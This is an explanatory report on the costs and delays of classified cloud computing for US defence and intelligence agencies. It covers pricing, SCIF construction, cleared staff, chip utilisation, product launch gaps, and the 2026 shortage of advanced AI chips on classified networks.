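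Agencies earn the credits by reaching migration milestones, according to the trade publication Channel Dive. An agency that moved years ago gets no credits for the work it already runs there. Channel Dive also questions whether the credits will change much, because classified modernisation can be slow and agencies may miss the milestones.

For an agency that does qualify for credits, the percentage saved depends on how long it stays with the supplier. Suppose it spends $10 million a year on a classified region for five years and earns $5 million in credits at the start. The credits halve its first-year bill but cut the five-year total by only 10%. When they run out, the agency pays the normal rate, and by then it has built its systems around one company's services. An agency comparing suppliers should spread any credits over the whole period it expects to stay.

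The $1 billion in credits is also a poor basis for estimating the premium. Amazon may be giving up profit to win work from government data centres, or its classified prices may be high enough to cover the credits.

### Fees for moving data out

Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in for free but charge an egress fee to take it out. The fee can also apply when data moves between two of a company's regions or from one classification level to another. Some buyers worry that these fees could make it expensive to leave a provider.

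*Cloud Computing* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's spending watchdog, suggests that the fees are small for the Pentagon. The department negotiated discounts of 35% to 100% on the fees under JWCC. In 2022 they made up about 1% of cloud fees at Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud-buying programme. Officials elsewhere in the department estimated that their fees were below 1%, but they had no documents to support the department-wide and Army estimates, so GAO couldn't check them.

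For an AI model, the fees are smaller still. In February 2023 Microsoft charged $0.02 per gigabyte to move data between commercial regions in North America. At that rate, moving 1,000 gigabytes of model weights would cost $20, and moving a thousand times as much data would cost $20,000. Even if a classified region charged a much higher rate, the fee would be small compared with the cost of running the chips.

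Switching providers can still be expensive for other reasons. Pentagon officials told GAO that agencies become dependent on a provider when their staff lack the skills to move or their systems rely on that provider's own services. Army officials also cited the time and work needed to move data and systems. JWCC gives customers up to 30 days after an order ends to retrieve their data, and requires the provider to send them an itemised estimate of the daily cost a week beforehand.

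### The dispute over Cloud One

Some customers buy cloud services through a programme office or a contractor that negotiates bulk discounts and charges for its work. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled one of these arrangements, the Air Force's Cloud One Next contract with the consultancy Accenture, and said this would save $1.4 billion, which was the most the government could have spent under the contract. The contract's roughly 1,300 customers still needed cloud services and had to move to JWCC, so any saving could only come from lower prices or overheads.

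People who had worked with Cloud One, speaking anonymously to Air & Space Forces Magazine, disagreed about whether there was any saving. One servicemember estimated that Accenture's discounts could have been worth up to $300 million if spending had reached the $1.4 billion limit. A programme manager said the cancellation was costing more than it saved, partly because staff had to spend time moving systems. A former Defense Department official, now in the industry, called Cloud One overpriced and said users didn't get the full discount it negotiated because part of it went towards running the programme's office.

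The $300 million estimate implies a discount of 18% if the $1.4 billion is the figure after the discount, or 21% if it is the figure before. Either is in the lower half of the Army programme's advertised range, yet the magazine describes Accenture's discounts as more valuable than the Army's. The two are consistent if the $300 million is only the extra saving over the Army's terms, but the article doesn't explain how the servicemember calculated it.

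The Air Force may not have had the figures to settle the argument. Its officials had told GAO in 2023 that a third party showed them one overall cost, including the third party's overheads, without itemizing the charges. They therefore couldn't tell how much of a discount reached users.

JWCC removes the reseller, but it makes costs harder to predict. Companies compete for each order, which can lower the price, but the customer doesn't know the price until the bids arrive. The programme manager also said that JWCC had fewer of the services that Cloud One's customers were using. DISA's 1% fee on outside orders is small compared with the disputed discounts.

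Contractor-run clouds inside government buildings can have extra charges too. Buck and colleagues found that one such service, which planned to add secret hosting, charged contract and facility fees on top of its server prices. An agency comparing it with a large provider's region would need to include those fees.

### What auditors can see

Auditors have trouble determining how much the Pentagon spends on cloud services, let alone what it pays per server. For fiscal year 2022, the Pentagon told the White House budget office that it planned to spend $1.1 billion on cloud services and migration for unclassified systems. Federal contract records show that it committed more than $3 billion to cloud contracts that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but GAO had concluded in June 2022 that the Pentagon was probably underreporting its cloud spending.

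GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), which covers 24 federal agencies, found that contract records weren't precise enough to add up spending on cloud services, so it left out the contract amounts. Officials at 17 of the agencies said controlling cloud costs had required changes in how they managed technology. GAO recommended that the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, address cloud cost management, but the agency disagreed.

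The same audit also cites the White House budget office's finding that prices for identical software routinely vary by up to 20% between agencies. If prices for classified cloud services vary as much, the difference between what two agencies pay in the same secret region could be as large as GovCloud's premium.

Officials who manage JWCC should have much more data than outsiders. DISA requires each company to report every month on the value of each order and the money spent so far. The companies must also report how many processor cores, including those in AI chips, are in use and how many are free, and break the usage down by service and order line. Since the order lines for cloud services are split by classification level, DISA could use complete reports to calculate the average price of each service at each level by dividing spending by usage.

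It isn't clear that anyone has calculated the difference. In 2023 a DISA official told GAO that JWCC's tracking tool did not break spending down finely enough to identify egress fees. The Defense Department agreed to plan for better tracking to manage cloud costs, with guidance due by mid-2025, but this would not make classified prices public.

The Pentagon may also have had little reason to press for better price data. Its officials told GAO that hosting was a small part of a project's total cost, and that they chose cloud services mainly for technical reasons. That reasoning applies better to an ordinary office system than to a large AI service, where renting chips could be one of the biggest costs.

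### Why allied totals don't help

Other governments have announced total costs for their own top-secret clouds, but these may not substitute for the missing US prices. In July 2024 Australia and Amazon announced a top-secret cloud for Australian defence and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. That averages at least A$200 million a year, or about A$22,800 an hour.

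Calculating a unit price from that total requires knowing what the money buys. If it paid only for AI chips running all the time, each chip would cost about A$22.80 an hour if there were 1,000 of them, or A$2.28 if there were 10,000. The total presumably also covers buildings, ordinary servers, storage, security and staff, in unknown proportions. It also includes the cost of starting a new system, which an agency renting space in an existing US region wouldn't pay in the same way.

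The Pentagon's JWCC totals have the same limitation. Without the number of servers and hours they cover, the totals can't show whether the department was paying more or less than a commercial customer.

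## Why does classified compute cost more to provide?

A company that opens a classified region pays for a more secure building, a separate copy of its management software, cleared staff and repeated government approvals. It also has fewer customers to share those costs. At a large site full of AI chips, the shortage of customers could add the most to the cost, because the chips are so expensive that leaving them idle costs more than securing the building. At small sites, staff and construction can add more. Providers don't publish what their classified regions cost to run, so any estimate has to start from commercial data centres and add each extra cost.

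### The cost of a GPU-hour

The hourly cost of a chip depends on what the provider spends on it each year and how many hours it works:

cost per GPU-hour = (yearly cost of equipment + yearly cost of building + yearly operations) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

A year has 8,760 hours. Equipment and building costs are the purchase prices plus financing, spread over the expected years of use. Operating costs include electricity, staff and maintenance.

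In an illustrative case, a chip costs $7,000 a year for equipment, $1,000 for the building and $2,000 for operations. If it is busy 80% of the time, each useful hour costs $1.43. Doubling the building cost alone raises that to $1.57, and doubling operations alone raises it to $1.71. Halving utilisation alone, to 40%, raises it to $2.85.

Recent commercial figures give a similar result. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the AI industry, models a typical US data centre with one gigawatt of Nvidia GB200 systems and estimates its total cost at $8.5 million per megawatt per year. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year, with servers making up 60% of the total yearly cost.

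Epoch converts upfront costs to yearly ones by multiplying equipment costs by 0.24 and building costs by 0.13, which is lower because buildings last longer. Yearly costs then come to about $5.8 billion for servers and networking (68%), $1.8 billion for the building and its power and cooling systems (21%), and $0.9 billion for operations (11%).

Assuming each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, it costs roughly $17,000 a year: $11,600 for equipment, $3,600 for the building and $1,800 for operations. The 2-kilowatt assumption affects the dollar amounts in the table but not the percentages.

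| Change | Cost per GPU-hour | Increase | Increase in the first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (80% utilisation) | $2.43 | – | – |
| Building cost doubles | $2.94 | 21% | 10% |
| Operations cost doubles | $2.68 | 11% | 20% |
| Utilisation halves to 40% | $4.85 | 100% | 100% |

With Epoch's figures, the building affects the cost of compute more than operations do, the reverse of the first example, but idle time affects it far more than either. Halving utilisation would raise the cost as much as making the building almost six times as expensive.

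The table slightly overstates the cost of idle chips, because they use less electricity than busy ones. Epoch's inputs imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total cost. Even if idle chips used no power, halving utilisation would raise the cost of a useful hour by 93%.

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, also from Epoch AI, puts the upfront cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware. With these figures, equipment makes up about 73% of yearly costs and the building only 18%, so secure construction matters slightly less than in the other Epoch estimate.

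### A hardened building

Large SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot, and smaller or more complex ones often cost more than $1,000, according to *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), a guide from the accounting and consulting firm Plante Moran. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. The money pays for intrusion alarms, shielding against stray radio signals, and inspections during construction. Everyone on the building site must be a US citizen, and some need clearances, which limits the choice of contractors.

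Secure construction adds a fairly small percentage to the total cost of an AI data hall because the hall holds very expensive equipment in a small space. On the assumptions above, the 72 chips in one GB200 rack cost about $3.5 million with their servers and networking. Suppose a site needs 5,000 square feet of SCIF for each megawatt, or about 500 chips, and secure construction adds a full $1,000 per square foot. That would add $5 million to the building's cost of about $14 million per megawatt. Spread over the building's life, the addition would raise the total yearly cost by about 8%, or about 4% at $500 per square foot.

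The floor area is a guess, and a site with more space around its racks would cost more. But the calculation counts the whole SCIF price as an extra cost, even though some of it covers walls, floors and wiring that any building needs.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives an idea of what drives the cost, although it expired in 2014 and its prices are out of date. It estimates the extra construction cost of a SCIF as a multiple of the cost of an ordinary office. For a US site of 50,000 square feet or more, the multiple is 0.7 without electromagnetic shielding and 1.4 with it. For a site under 5,000 square feet, the multiples are 1.0 and 1.7.

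Security staff who watch the builders are a separate cost. In the Corps's example of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside an Army headquarters, they cost $1.7 million, more than the $1.5 million for the extra construction.

A secret region that holds no SCI doesn't need a SCIF, so its building should cost less than these figures suggest.

### A second copy of the cloud

Cloud companies run their regions with software that creates accounts, checks passwords, assigns machines to customers and tracks usage. A sealed region can't reach the commercial copy of this software, so it needs its own.

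*AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk by Amazon employees Don McGarry and Michelle Thissen, describes how AWS builds regions. AWS groups its regions into partitions, and each partition has its own services for identity and internet addresses, which is why GovCloud customers need separate accounts. Each region also needs hundreds of other services, many of which depend on one another. For example, Amazon's rented servers and its storage service each need the other to run.

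AWS starts a new region's software inside an existing region while the data centres are still under construction. It then moves the software over a network link, which it cuts once the new region can run by itself. McGarry and Thissen didn't discuss classified regions, but a provider may not be able to use this method for its first one, because a live link to a commercial region would breach the isolation. For its earliest regions, AWS sent staff out with portable drives to install the first software by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes. A second secret region should be easier, since the provider can start its software inside the first.

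The management software costs about the same to set up and maintain whether the region has 1,000 AI chips or 100,000.

Backup capacity also raises costs. AWS regions have at least three availability zones. If an agency runs its service across three zones and wants it to keep running if one fails, the other two must be able to carry the full load, so it can normally use at most two-thirds of its chips. If it keeps a complete copy in a second region, it can use at most half. Compared with 80% utilisation, those limits raise the cost of each useful chip-hour by 20% and 60% respectively.

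Classified customers have reasons to want backups in other regions. Microsoft now lists three regions for its secret cloud, more than 500 miles apart, and an Army official quoted by AWS described Amazon's second secret region as a backup site for combat applications. Commercial customers keep backups too, but their provider can rent the spare machines to someone else until an emergency, whereas only other approved users could rent those in a classified region. An agency can recover some of the cost by running fine-tuning or other interruptible work on its backup chips.

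### Cleared staff

Cleared workers earned an average of $126,125 in 2025, almost 6% more than the year before, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026), a survey by a recruitment site. People with a Defense Department secret clearance averaged $107,439, and those with top-secret clearance and access to SCI averaged $139,261. Workers who had passed a polygraph test earned about $149,000, compared with $118,680 for those without a current one.

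The clearance doesn't explain all of these differences. Pay in the survey rises steeply with experience, and cleared workers around Washington earn about $20,000 more than those elsewhere. The survey has no matched group of uncleared workers, so it can't show how much more a provider pays a cleared engineer than an equally skilled uncleared one.

Higher pay alone would barely affect the cost of a large AI site. Epoch's figures imply that all operations other than electricity, including maintenance and taxes, cost about $0.3 billion a year per gigawatt. Even if all these costs rose by 30%, the total cost would rise by only about 1%.

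The number of people needed matters more. Commercial providers spread their engineers' time over many regions and countries. ProPublica found that Microsoft's global workforce conflicted with US staffing rules for the Pentagon's cloud, so Microsoft hired cleared "digital escorts" in the United States to enter commands for engineers abroad. Many of the escorts lacked the skills to check the commands, and some earned barely more than minimum wage. Microsoft told ProPublica that its staff and contractors worked in line with government requirements. The arrangement covered sensitive but unclassified systems. In a secret region, everyone with access must be a cleared US citizen, so the provider needs its own skilled, cleared staff.

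Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave, so a region with 20 such posts would need about 100. At the average pay for staff with top-secret clearance and SCI access, plus benefits and overheads, each person might cost $200,000 a year, or $20 million in total. The table adds this hypothetical $20 million to the existing cost of $17,000 per chip.

| Chips at the site | Extra staff cost per chip per year | Cost per GPU-hour at 80% utilisation | At 40% utilisation |
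|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $5.28 | $10.56 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $2.71 | $5.42 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $2.45 | $4.91 |

The last row is probably too low, because a large site would need more than 100 extra people. But staff numbers don't have to grow in proportion to the number of chips, and even a site with 1,000 chips needs someone on duty overnight.

A contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a first top-secret clearance and 197 days for a secret one, according to ClearanceJobs. The top-secret background investigation takes 97 days and the decision takes another 126. An employer that paid a worker $139,261 a year throughout a 243-day wait would spend about $93,000 before that person could start classified work. However, the worker may do other work in the meantime, or may be allowed to start early on a preliminary decision.

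Official figures look better because they cover less. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows investigations for top-secret and similar positions falling from 157 days to 60, but that counts only the fastest 90% of cases and excludes the decision stage. Meanwhile, the backlog of investigations has grown from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000. In March, an industry representative at NISPPAC (2026), a committee where contractors and officials discuss industrial security, complained about rising decision times and slow access to SCI.

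By contrast, the Defense Department needs only about two days to accept someone it has already vetted. A provider that needs staff quickly therefore has a strong reason to hire people who already hold clearances, which helps explain why cleared workers can get higher pay.

### Waiting for approval

Providers' spending on accreditation doesn't appear to be public. Assessors' fees are probably small compared with the cost of the chips, at least at a large site. A hypothetical $2 million a year in fees would add $2,000 per chip annually at a site with 1,000 chips, but only $20 at one with 100,000.

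Delay is likely to cost more. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that is about $10,000 per chip, or $27 per chip for each day of delay.

Carnegie modelled delays in general, such as waits for permits and grid connections, not security approvals. A provider can avoid much of the loss by getting the building approved before it buys the chips. The loss is greatest when finished machines sit idle awaiting approval. If chips with a useful life of five years sit unused for the first six months, the equipment cost of each remaining hour rises by 11%.

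This can happen again if a provider faces another wait when it adds a new type of chip or a new AI service.

### Patches and spare parts

Updates and repairs take longer when staff must scan every incoming file and work inside the boundary. If a machine breaks, the manufacturer's engineers may not be able to see its error logs until someone has reviewed them for classified information.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an extreme version of this isolation, meant to protect AI models from the most capable foreign governments. The think tank's design uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make such sites unsuitable for general use, though it recommends them for national security. Existing classified regions don't have to follow this design, but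 they share some of its difficulties with updates and repairs.

There is no good public figure for how long these imports take, but the effect of slower repairs is easy to estimate. If each machine breaks down once a year and takes three days to repair, less than 1% of the machines are out of service at any time. If repairs take three weeks because parts and technicians need security checks, that share rises to almost 6%, which raises the cost of each useful hour by about 5%. The provider could instead keep more spares on site, and holding 5% more equipment would add about 3.4% to the total cost.

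### Too few customers to fill the chips

A commercial provider can keep its chips busy because its customers need them at different times, and it can sell spare capacity at a discount. A classified region has fewer customers, and most are in the same country and work similar hours. If analysts used an AI service only during a 50-hour working week, its chips would be busy at most 30% of the time.

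A simple model shows how much the number of customers matters. Suppose each agency needs 100 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the provider installs enough to cover the average plus two standard deviations. If the agencies' needs are independent of one another, then with n agencies:

utilisation = 1 ÷ (1 + 2/√n)

With one agency, the provider needs 300 chips and uses 33% of them on average. With four agencies, it needs 800 and uses 50%, and with 100, it needs 12,000 and uses 83%. At Epoch's costs, serving four agencies instead of 100 would raise the cost of each hour a chip is in use from $2.33 to $3.88, even with no change in the building or the staff.

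But the agencies' needs may not be independent. In a military crisis, many of them would want more computing at once. If their demand always rose and fell together, utilisation would stay at 33% no matter how many agencies joined.

No provider publishes the utilisation of its classified AI chips, so the fall from 80% to 40% is an assumption. Epoch's model includes a utilisation rate of 71%, but that measures the share of a data centre's power capacity in use, not the share of hours that customers pay for.

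Classified chips could be busier than commercial ones if there are too few of them. A provider that installs only enough chips for average demand will keep them busy, but its customers will have to wait when demand is high. Agencies can also fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, such as translating a backlog of documents. But a service that has to answer immediately in an emergency needs some chips that are usually idle.

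### When buildings and staff matter more

Small sites are the clearest exception. In the staffing example, the extra $20 million in staff costs more than doubles the cost of each chip at a site with fewer than about 1,200 chips, a larger increase than halving utilisation would cause.

The building can also account for much of the cost if it holds very little equipment. A 1,000-square-foot SCIF at $1,000 per square foot costs $1 million, or about $130,000 a year at Epoch's rate for buildings. If the room holds one rack of 72 chips, this adds about $1,800 per chip a year, an increase of 11%. If it holds a single server with eight chips, it adds $16,250 per chip, almost as much as all the other costs combined. The building can likewise be a large share of the cost of ordinary servers, which are much cheaper than AI servers but need the same walls and guards.

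Retrofit costs are harder to predict. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warns that bringing an existing SCIF up to current standards may cost more than rebuilding it, because the work can affect the walls and internal structure. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that some SCIFs now in use may not be secure enough for their owners to renew a contract or find a new tenant.

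If a short lease means a provider has to recover the cost of a building as quickly as the cost of its servers, Epoch's yearly rate for the building rises from 0.13 to 0.24. That adds about 18% to the total cost of an AI site, even if construction is no more expensive.

Several moderate cost increases can also add up to a large one. If the building cost doubled and operations tripled, the total would rise by 42%, which has about the same effect as a fall in utilisation from 80% to 56%. So a large classified site that stayed busy could still cost much more to run than a commercial one.

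### The case for charging more

Providers have to recover these costs, probably from the agencies that use classified regions. Providers also take on a risk that they mostly avoid in commercial regions. JWCC customers can generally leave without a long commitment, and the provider can't freely move its classified equipment. If an agency leaves after three years, the provider may have no other use for the chips.

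Epoch's model gives an idea of how much that risk could add to costs. If the equipment in its one-gigawatt data centre lasted only three years, the yearly cost would be about $13 billion instead of $8.5 billion, or 53% more. A provider that expected only three years of demand might therefore want to charge more than a provider with a firm five-year commitment.

Providers could also charge more than their higher costs justify, because few companies can host secret or top-secret data and agencies find it hard to switch. Outsiders can't tell how much of a premium is cost and how much is profit without knowing the providers' costs.

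Oracle says it charges the same prices in its classified and commercial regions. Its post for intelligence agencies doesn't explain how it can afford to, but two other selling points in the post might lower its costs. Oracle says it offers the same services in every region, which could save it from maintaining a reduced version for the government. It also automates work such as managing databases, which could reduce the number of staff each region needs.

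Oracle still has to pay for cleared staff. It says that people with top-secret clearance and SCI access run all of its national security regions from secure operations centres. Automation may reduce the number of people needed, which would help most at small sites, but it doesn't bring in customers to use idle chips.

A simpler explanation is that Oracle can spread the extra cost over all its customers. Suppose classified work makes up 2% of its business and costs 50% more to provide. Oracle could cover the difference by raising every price by 1%, which few commercial customers would notice. If AI increased the classified share to 20%, the increase would have to be 10%, and Oracle would risk losing commercial customers to cheaper rivals. It could avoid raising prices by asking agencies to commit to a minimum amount of use. The hourly price would then stay the same, but agencies would also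 pay for any committed hours they didn't use.

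## How far do classified regions lag behind commercial ones?

Amazon's classified regions have received some products about two months after its commercial regions, and others more than five years after. AI models now seem to arrive fairly quickly once a region has the service that hosts them. The newest AI chips take longer because they need buildings that the government didn't pay for in time. This delay kept US spy agencies from using some of the best AI models on their classified networks in 2026.

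### What a month of delay costs

If a new server does more work per dollar than the old one, the cost of waiting for it is:

cost of delay = monthly spending × (1 − 1 ÷ improvement) × months of delay

Here "improvement" is the work per dollar on the new server divided by the work per dollar on the old one. For example, Amazon's C7i servers, which have no AI chips, reached the secret region on 30 July 2025, about 22 months after their commercial release. AWS (2025) lists their price performance as up to 15% better than the previous model's, the C6i. An agency spending $100,000 a month on C6i servers could have done the same work for as little as about $87,000, so the wait cost it up to $287,000. This assumes that the price ratio between the two models would have been the same in the secret region as in commercial ones, and that the agency would have switched immediately.

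Waiting costs more when the new machine is a bigger improvement. Suppose a new AI chip does twice as much work per dollar and an agency spends $1 million a month on the old one. Waiting 22 months for the new chip would cost the agency $11 million, half of what it would spend in that time.

The loss may not end when the new chip arrives, because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, typically releases another every year. A region that stays two years behind commercial regions would therefore stay about two generations behind. If each generation did 40% more work per dollar, customers in that region would keep paying almost twice as much as commercial customers for the same work.

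### How long products take to arrive

The table shows the month each product first became generally available to commercial customers and the month it reached a classified region. The products include the four providers' main services for hosting AI models, such as Amazon's Bedrock. Claude is a family of AI models developed by Anthropic.

| Product | Commercial release | Classified release | Gap in months |
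|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Savings Plans | November 2019 | Secret, July 2025 | 68 |
| Amazon C7i servers | September 2023 | Secret, July 2025 | 22 |
| Amazon Bedrock | September 2023 | Top secret, January 2025 | 16 |
| Amazon Bedrock | September 2023 | Secret, November 2025 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Bedrock | June 2024 | Top secret, January 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock | September 2025 | Secret, November 2025 | 2 |
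| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | January 2023 | Both levels by April 2025 | Up to 27 |
| Google's Gemini models | December 2023 | Isolated version, August 2025 | 20 |
| Oracle's generative AI service | January 2024 | No public date | Unknown |
| Nvidia Grace Blackwell servers on Amazon's cloud | July 2025 | Still short in May 2026 | At least 10 |

The Google row is less certain than the Amazon rows. Google released Gemini for its isolated hardware in August 2025, but an agency may have needed more time to install and approve the hardware. None of the four providers appears to publish when AI chips reach its classified regions.

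The longest gap was 68 months, for Savings Plans. A shortage of machines can't explain that delay, because a Savings Plan is only a billing arrangement. Amazon may have had to adapt the secret region's separate billing software, or its customers there may have had little interest in long commitments.

The gaps don't always increase with the classification level either. Bedrock reached AWS's top-secret cloud on 13 January 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025). AWS promised then to add more AI services to its classified regions throughout the year, but Bedrock didn't reach the secret cloud until ten months later, on 22 November. It launched there with only three models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025): a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Amazon's smaller Nova Lite, and a model that turns text into numbers for use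 in search.

Adding a model to an existing service should be quicker than building the service. AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on commercial Bedrock in September 2025. AWS (2025) announced it for GovCloud on 10 November, and the government version was in the secret region 12 days later. But Amazon was opening a new service that month and could be expected to include a recent model, so this one fast launch doesn't establish that later models will also arrive within two months.

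An anonymous Pentagon official described an even shorter wait, saying the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official was quoted in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The article doesn't identify the network, so the example may be from an unclassified system.

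The table probably understates how far the classified regions lag, because it mostly covers products that did arrive. A service that Amazon never brought to the secret region has no launch date to compare. Third-party software is also limited. When Amazon opened its software marketplace in the secret region, intelligence customers could choose from 170 products made by 30 companies, according to AWS, while the commercial marketplace has thousands.

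Announcements can also make the delay look shorter than it is. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025) appeared in June, but the region didn't open until October. A service may be installed before customers can use it for secret work. The first secret region opened in 2017, and DISA later added 11 more services to its approval.

### Does Oracle avoid the delay?

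Oracle says it offers every cloud service in every region, including its classified ones. If classified customers could also use each service from the day of its commercial release, Oracle's classified regions would not lag behind its commercial ones, and those customers would avoid most of the costs described above.

Some of this is plausible, because Oracle designed its cloud so that it could install a complete region for a single customer. A company that builds every region from the same software has less to adapt for a classified one. This approach should work well for databases, storage and ordinary servers.

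The claim is harder to accept for new services, because DISA would still have to approve each one before customers could put secret data on it. Amazon often publishes dated launch notices for its classified regions, but Oracle doesn't appear to, so outsiders can't measure the wait.

A region can also offer an AI service without having enough machines to run it. It could have only a few dozen suitable chips. An agency comparing Oracle with Amazon should ask when each service was approved at the level it needs, which chips it runs on, and how many of them are free. On public evidence, Oracle may well have a shorter delay for basic services, but there is no good reason to believe it has avoided the shortage of new AI chips.

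### The 2026 chip shortage

The New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported in May 2026 that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to approve the money. In the meantime, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes ("reprogramming") to get computing capacity sooner.

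The officials said the classified networks didn't have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which combines ordinary processors with AI chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed it, so the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies on those networks had trouble testing or using these models. The agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud, so they depended mainly on Amazon's building schedule.

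The article doesn't explain why ChatGPT needed this chip, but the model's size is one likely reason. A very large model has to be split across many chips that constantly exchange data. A Grace Blackwell rack connects 72 chips closely enough to work almost as one machine, while older Nvidia servers typically connect eight. Developers can often adapt a model to older chips, but it may run slowly or cost much more per answer. Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation, and the White House let the NSA keep using Mythos partly to work around the shortage.

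Besides more chips, the NSA needed a separate deal between OpenAI and the government before it could use ChatGPT, because the company's contract with the Pentagon didn't cover the agency.

Meanwhile, customers with less sensitive data were getting newer models. On 3 June 2026, within weeks of the report on the shortage, AWS (2026) made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 available in one of its GovCloud regions. In September, AWS (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which it called a new frontier model. Spy agencies could do some of their work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. Even the choice of questions might show an outsider an agency's interests.

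White House spokesman Steven Cheung didn't confirm the shortage. He attacked the report's "selectively sourced, unverified claims" and said the United States was leading the world in technology. Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the intelligence agencies declined to comment. Pentagon officials later told the New York Times that the military had kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That could be true of the military's unclassified systems even if the spy agencies' classified networks were short of chips. The May report is the better guide to those networks because it is more specific about the chips, models and agencies, although outsiders can't check it.

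### Why new chips need new buildings

Grace Blackwell systems need far more power per rack than older equipment does. At the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed in the previous section, a rack of 72 chips needs about 144 kilowatts. A hypothetical classified hall with one megawatt of power, designed for 100 ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each, could power only six Grace Blackwell racks, leaving the other 94 places empty.

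Even those six racks would need major building work. The existing cables couldn't carry 144 kilowatts to one rack, and fans couldn't remove that much heat from such a small space. Grace Blackwell needs liquid cooling, so the owner would have to install pipes, pumps and equipment to release the heat outside. In a SCIF, the accrediting official would presumably have to review any new openings in the walls. The workers would need clearances or escorts, and other classified systems in the same hall might be running while they worked.

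A modern commercial AI site may already have enough power and cooling, but converting it is slow. The provider would have to move its commercial customers out and make the site meet the rules for isolation, staffing and construction, and officials could demand changes to existing walls. The Philadelphia Inquirer likewise reports that companies can't quickly upgrade commercial or unclassified data centres for classified work, and that agencies would face a significant delay even if Congress approved the money immediately.

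The government could have avoided some of this delay if the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had set aside enough money in past years for buildings that could hold the current chips. They budgeted too little partly because new models need more computing power than many experts expected even a year or two earlier.

Senator Mike Rounds also told a March 2026 hearing that defence technology budgets had long absorbed cuts to pay for more immediate priorities. He said the Pentagon had to specify how much computing it would need for AI before it could build the capacity (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations*, 2026). Approvals add to the delay. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told the same hearing that the department's risk-approval process was broken and fragmented, and that offices found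 it very difficult to reuse one another's assessments. The hearing was about defence networks in general, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove that the same problems caused the spy agencies' shortage.

The spy agencies' main shortage is probably of places to put AI chips rather than of the chips themselves, though reports differ. The New York Times describes worldwide demand that chipmakers can't meet. Constantin, writing about CoreWeave's plan to put AI chips in SCIFs, says the constraint is clearance, not chips. Amazon's purchases give some support to Constantin. The company has announced plans to install more than a million Nvidia chips starting in 2026 and two million more in 2027 and 2028, so it could probably find 100,000 for classified work if it had approved buildings ready.

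### Has Congress approved the money?

There appears to be no public record that Congress had approved the $9 billion by early December 2026. The relevant budgets are mostly secret, so Congress could have approved some of the money without disclosing it.

For intelligence spending, Congress normally passes an authorisation act, which sets policy and permits spending, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its authorisation bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the amounts in a classified annex. The public part has 11 sections on AI, on subjects such as targeting and security research, but none is about buying chips or building data centres for the agencies.

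The report gives the total request for the National Intelligence Program, the main US intelligence budget, as $81.9 billion. The $9 billion for chips would equal 11% of that. Officials published the total on 21 April, about a month before the chip request became public, and it isn't clear whether the total included the chips.

The House version is more encouraging but no more precise. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its bill on 20 July and said the bill would significantly increase funding for access to frontier AI models for intelligence and cyber missions. The unclassified text gives no further details, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), so the money could pay for chips or for software licences.

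The House Appropriations Committee advanced its 2027 defence spending bill in June by 34 votes to 27. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that members added a requirement to scrutinise proposed data centres on military bases. Bases are an obvious place for classified AI sites because they already have guards and fences, so the requirement could slow some projects even if Congress funds them.

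At Epoch AI's commercial cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $9 billion would build about 240 megawatts of capacity, enough for roughly 118,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. The $800 million would pay for about 10,500 chips. The real numbers would probably be lower, because classified buildings cost more and some of the money may go to other things.

### Which chips have arrived?

Public information is mostly about plans, and no company or agency appears to have announced that Grace Blackwell systems are running in a classified region. Some may be, since the $800 million was meant to bring capacity sooner and suppliers rarely discuss classified equipment.

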